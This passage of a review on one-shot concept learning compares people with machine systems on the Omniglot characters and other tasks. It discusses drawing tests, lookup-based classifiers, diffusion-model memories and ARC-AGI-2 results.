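Lake and colleagues judged the drawing tasks with "visual Turing tests". In the test of new examples, a judge compared nine drawings by people with nine by the program and had to pick out the program's set. An accuracy of 50% means that judges could not tell the two sets apart. The researchers repeated the tests with weakened versions of the model, including one with some of its learned probabilities disrupted and another limited to a single stroke per character.

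| Task | Full model | Learned probabilities disrupted | One stroke only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples of a character | 52% | 80% | 65% |
| Films of a character being drawn | 59% | 71% | |
| New characters for an alphabet | 49% | 69% | |
| New characters, freely invented | 51% | 64% | 68% |

The same changes also raised the classification error rate, from 3.3% to 11.0% with disrupted probabilities and to 14.0% with a single stroke. So the knowledge that makes BPL's drawings convincing also helps it match drawings. The 2013 paper tested a more extreme version, which could only shift, resize and blur the stored drawing. It misclassified at least 18% of queries, and judges picked out its drawings 92% of the time because they were too alike.

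The 49% for new alphabet characters overstates how hard it was to tell the two sets apart. Of the 35 judges, 8 were right significantly more often than chance and 10 significantly less often. A judge who is reliably wrong can still tell the sets apart but has misjudged which one came from the machine, so about half of the judges noticed some difference. By contrast, only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance on new examples of a character.

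BPL also does not represent some features that people notice in characters, such as symmetry, parallel lines, and optional parts like the crossbar of a 7.

Another problem, as *Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) points out, is that the Omniglot participants were copying characters, which left them little room for invention. A model trained on their drawings can learn how much careful copies differ, but not how far people would stray from the original if they were free to.

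In 2019 Lake and colleagues found that some neural networks that draw new examples of a character varied it too much and others too little. *Latent Representation Matters* (2024) scores a drawing's originality by its distance from the example, and its recognisability by whether a one-shot classifier assigns it to the right class. The aim is to come close to the human values on both, since a perfect copy would be easy to recognise but not original. Any errors the classifier makes also affect the recognisability scores.

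### The case for plain matching

Someone who only needs to classify characters has little reason to care whether the system can draw them. The network that compares parts of two images could not draw, but it had a lower error rate than people on characters from a single alphabet. Accurate classification therefore doesn't require the other four abilities, though they may reduce the training needed.

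People also do not learn from a single example alone. The adults in Lake and colleagues' experiments had been reading and writing for decades. To compare models with people without that experience, Kosoy, Belyi and colleagues (2021), in *The Omniglot Jr. challenge*, collected Omniglot characters drawn by children aged 3 to 6. After training on the children's data, BPL classified characters more accurately than the children and drew more adult-looking letters. Kosoy and colleagues propose that models instead aim to reproduce the distinctive mistakes children make.

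BPL also has a large head start, because its designers built in pen strokes, pauses and connections. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that this structure is prewired and call such assumptions "controversial". The structure suits handwriting, but a photograph of a giraffe has no strokes. Lake and colleagues suggest extending the approach to speech, gestures, tools and furniture, but each would need its own kinds of parts and relations. An embedding trained on web photographs can handle giraffes and furniture without anyone designing these, although it represents each less richly.

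Human one-shot learning may be closer to a lookup than the objection implies. The review *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes the possibility that people learn new objects through fast changes in the connections between neurons, on top of visual features they already have. That would resemble storing an example in a frozen embedding.

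*How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?* tests this kind of explanation. It combines image networks with simple learning rules and gives each combination the same one-shot experiment as human participants, with 36 tests of generalisation. The models generalised less well than people. The best 1% came fairly close to the human pattern, with an error of about 0.06 compared with 0.02 from measurement noise alone, but every model differed significantly from people. Fast learning on top of fixed features therefore seems to explain much, but not all, of what people do in this task.

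### What people draw after one example

People can choose correctly between pictures just by comparing them, so an experiment that asks them to choose cannot show whether they have learned more than a lookup would. In *One-shot generalization in humans revealed through a drawing task* (2022), Tiedemann, Morgenstern and colleagues therefore asked people to draw new members of a category. They made eight abstract outlines, some with a striking part such as a spike or a twirl. For each outline, 17 people each drew 12 new objects that belonged to the same category but were not copies, for a total of 1,632 drawings.

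A second group copied the outlines as exactly as possible. Judges who saw one of these copies next to a new drawing correctly picked out the copy 95% of the time, so the new drawings were not just inaccurate copies. They were still easy to recognise, as fifteen other people sorted 320 of them into the eight categories and were right 86% of the time, where chance is 12.5%. Even for the quarter of the drawings that looked least like the original, they were right 79% of the time.

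The drawings closely matched the original outlines in whether their edges were straight or curved, with a correlation of 0.99. People changed the size and orientation of individual parts much more freely. They also largely agreed on which parts of a shape were distinctive.

The last experiment tested whether these parts determine the category. Tiedemann and colleagues replaced one part of a drawing with a part from another category's outline and asked new participants to sort the altered drawings.

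| Change to the drawing | Sorted into the original category |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Least distinctive part replaced | 69% |
| Most distinctive part replaced | 32% |

Replacing a distinctive part usually changed people's answers, even though the part often made up only a small share of the outline. In most cases, their answers moved towards the category the new part came from. People had apparently decided from a single example that the spike mattered but the exact width of the body did not.

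Tiedemann and colleagues conclude that people infer a generative model, an idea of the process that produces a category's members. The drawings are good evidence that people can form such an idea. The sorting results are weaker evidence, because a lookup could produce the same pattern if its embedding gave a lone spike more weight than the rest of the outline. One could check this by storing the eight outlines in a frozen embedding and classifying the 320 drawings, with and without the replaced parts.

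The study has some limits. The researchers designed the outlines by hand and deliberately gave some of them distinctive parts. Such clues may be less common in natural objects. Each participant also drew from all eight outlines, so earlier shapes could have influenced later drawings.

### One-shot learning without pretraining

All the systems discussed so far that do well on Omniglot first learned from many other characters. In *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, Zou and Kurtz (2024) asked how much a system can do without that earlier learning.

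Their method treats the ink in a drawing as a set of points and fits ten overlapping clouds to them, each a two-dimensional normal distribution. A cloud typically covers a piece of a stroke. The system then samples new points from the clouds, which gives a slightly looser version of the character. It does the same for the query and compares the two versions by

score = matching points − 1.4 × unmatched points,

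where points match if they are within a small distance of each other. It tries several small shifts and rotations of the query and keeps the best score. The stored character with the highest score gives the label, so this too is a nearest-neighbour lookup.

| Problem | Chance | Average distance between points | Zou and Kurtz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-way, any alphabet | 20% | 34.5% | 95.1% |
| 5-way, one alphabet | 20% | 31.2% | 86.6% |
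| 20-way, any alphabet | 5% | 19.3% | 84.2% |
| 20-way, one alphabet | 5% | 8.9% | 71.0% |

The 71.0% accuracy on the hardest problem is far below BPL's 96.7%, but about the same as Prototypical Networks achieved in a similar test after training on five alphabets. This suggests that a well-chosen way of comparing ink works about as well as an embedding trained on 146 characters.

The same clouds can also produce drawings. The system generates 500 loose versions of a character, trains a small network to compress and reconstruct them, samples new images from that network, and thins them to lines. Twenty judges picked out the machine's drawings 52.0% of the time for new characters in an alphabet and 47.5% for freely invented ones, neither reliably different from chance. For new examples of a given character they were right 57.5% of the time, significantly better than chance (p = 0.04). Zou and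 Kurtz average the three tasks and conclude that people could not tell the drawings apart. But judges did notice a difference when the task was to draw new examples, which is the only task that starts from a single character rather than ten.

A system without pretraining can still rely on prior knowledge. Zou and Kurtz say that theirs is not truly a blank slate, since it assumes that characters consist of a few compact regions of ink and that small shifts don't matter. They also chose the number of clouds and the penalty of 1.4 by measuring accuracy on separate validation problems. The system's assumptions are much weaker than BPL's, but they only make sense for black-and-white line drawings.

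The system shows that a lookup and a drawing program can share one memory. A stored example can support drawing only if the system keeps the details of position and shape that a drawing needs, and an ordinary embedding usually discards them.

### When a more exact memory recognises less

Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues (2026) studied image generators in *From Gist to Verbatim* and found that a memory should not keep as much of the example as possible. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1, a network that produces pictures by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They left the network's weights unchanged and trained only eight vectors of 1,024 numbers each, which steer it towards a single target image.

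This memory formed in two phases. Early in training, the network produced pictures that shared the target's content, such as the identity of a face, but varied in pose, clothing and lighting. Later it produced a near-perfect copy of the target every time. The match in content reached half of its total improvement about 21 times sooner than the match in exact appearance.

The researchers then used the memories for one-shot recognition. For each of 30 people, they trained one memory on a single image of the person's face. They also collected 300 other images of the same people with a different pose, expression or setting. To classify an image, they added noise to it and measured how well the network could remove the noise with each of the 30 memories. They chose the person whose memory gave the smallest error, so this is again a lookup, with the error as the distance.

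The system recognised 77% of the images after 25 training steps, but only 12% after 5,000 steps. Random guessing would get 3.3%. Over the same period, the memories became better at reproducing their own images. By the end, a single memory attracted 199 of the 300 queries, an extreme case of a hub, and the system never recognised 18 of the 30 people.

Saglietti and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Random vectors of the same length as the trained ones scored about as well as guessing. The trained vectors grew much longer during training, but giving all 30 memories equal length left accuracy at only 16.7% after 5,000 steps. Detailed captions of the training images, used instead of the memories, identified 19.3% of the queries, so the early memories held much more information about a person than the captions did.

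A drawing test of understanding should reward suitable variation as well as accuracy. The memories that could redraw their example almost perfectly were the worst at recognising the person, while the useful ones produced varied pictures of the same person. Tiedemann and colleagues also asked their participants to produce variations.

Stable Diffusion generated the faces, and the researchers made the test images by editing them with another generator. Photographs of real people could be harder. Saglietti and colleagues found the same two phases for real photographs, but closer together. With only one image of a person, it would also be difficult to know when to stop training, because the training error keeps falling while recognition gets worse. A lookup in a frozen embedding avoids this problem because it does not train on the stored example.

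### Limits of lookup and limits of machines

A lookup cannot draw a character or split it into strokes, but other systems do not necessarily share this limit. Several recent models handle parts of the Omniglot challenge. Simon, Mocaer and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying the Unknown*, trained a model that reads sequences of symbols from unfamiliar scripts after receiving a few labelled examples in its input, without retraining. *Bridging Vision, Language, and Mathematics* (2025) describes a model that redraws characters as programs made of smooth curves, much like BPL. It also worked on oracle bone script, an ancient Chinese script that was not in its training data, scoring 0.568, 15.9% higher than the general-purpose model GPT-4o.

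General-purpose models have sometimes done poorly at such tasks. In *Enabling Stroke-Level Structural Analysis of Hieroglyphic Scripts without Language-Specific Priors* (2026), GPT-5 scored very poorly at splitting Chinese characters into strokes. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this result is weak evidence of what machines can do now.

Another way to test such models is to see how far they extend a new name. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) gives a model one picture of an unfamiliar object with an invented name, along with four captioned pictures of similar-looking things. The model then has to name an altered version of the object. The study compares models with people on this task. Increasing the alteration step by step can show where a model stops using the name. In a lookup, an engineer sets this boundary in advance by choosing a similarity threshold.

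The difference between lookup and machines in general is clearest when the answer is not in memory. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the second grid follows from the first by an unstated rule. The solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. If the rule is to keep only the largest shape, a lookup would find the example grid most similar to the new one and return its partner, which contains the largest shape from the example instead of the new grid. Even a perfect embedding would not help, because the correct grid is not stored in memory.

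Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on these puzzles. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb", November 2026). Machines can therefore now infer a rule from a few examples, although a nearest-neighbour lookup still can't. Like the embedding in a one-shot classifier, GPT-6.2 Astra had a great deal of training before it received those few examples.

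Sometimes a single example is enough to convey a rule. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) gave video generators such as Omni 1.1 one input and its transformed version, then had them transform a new input in the same way. One task was a deliberately difficult scrambling of colours, where the new red channel, for instance, is the inverse of the old blue one. A single example reduced Omni 1.1's error substantially, and further examples could reduce it more.
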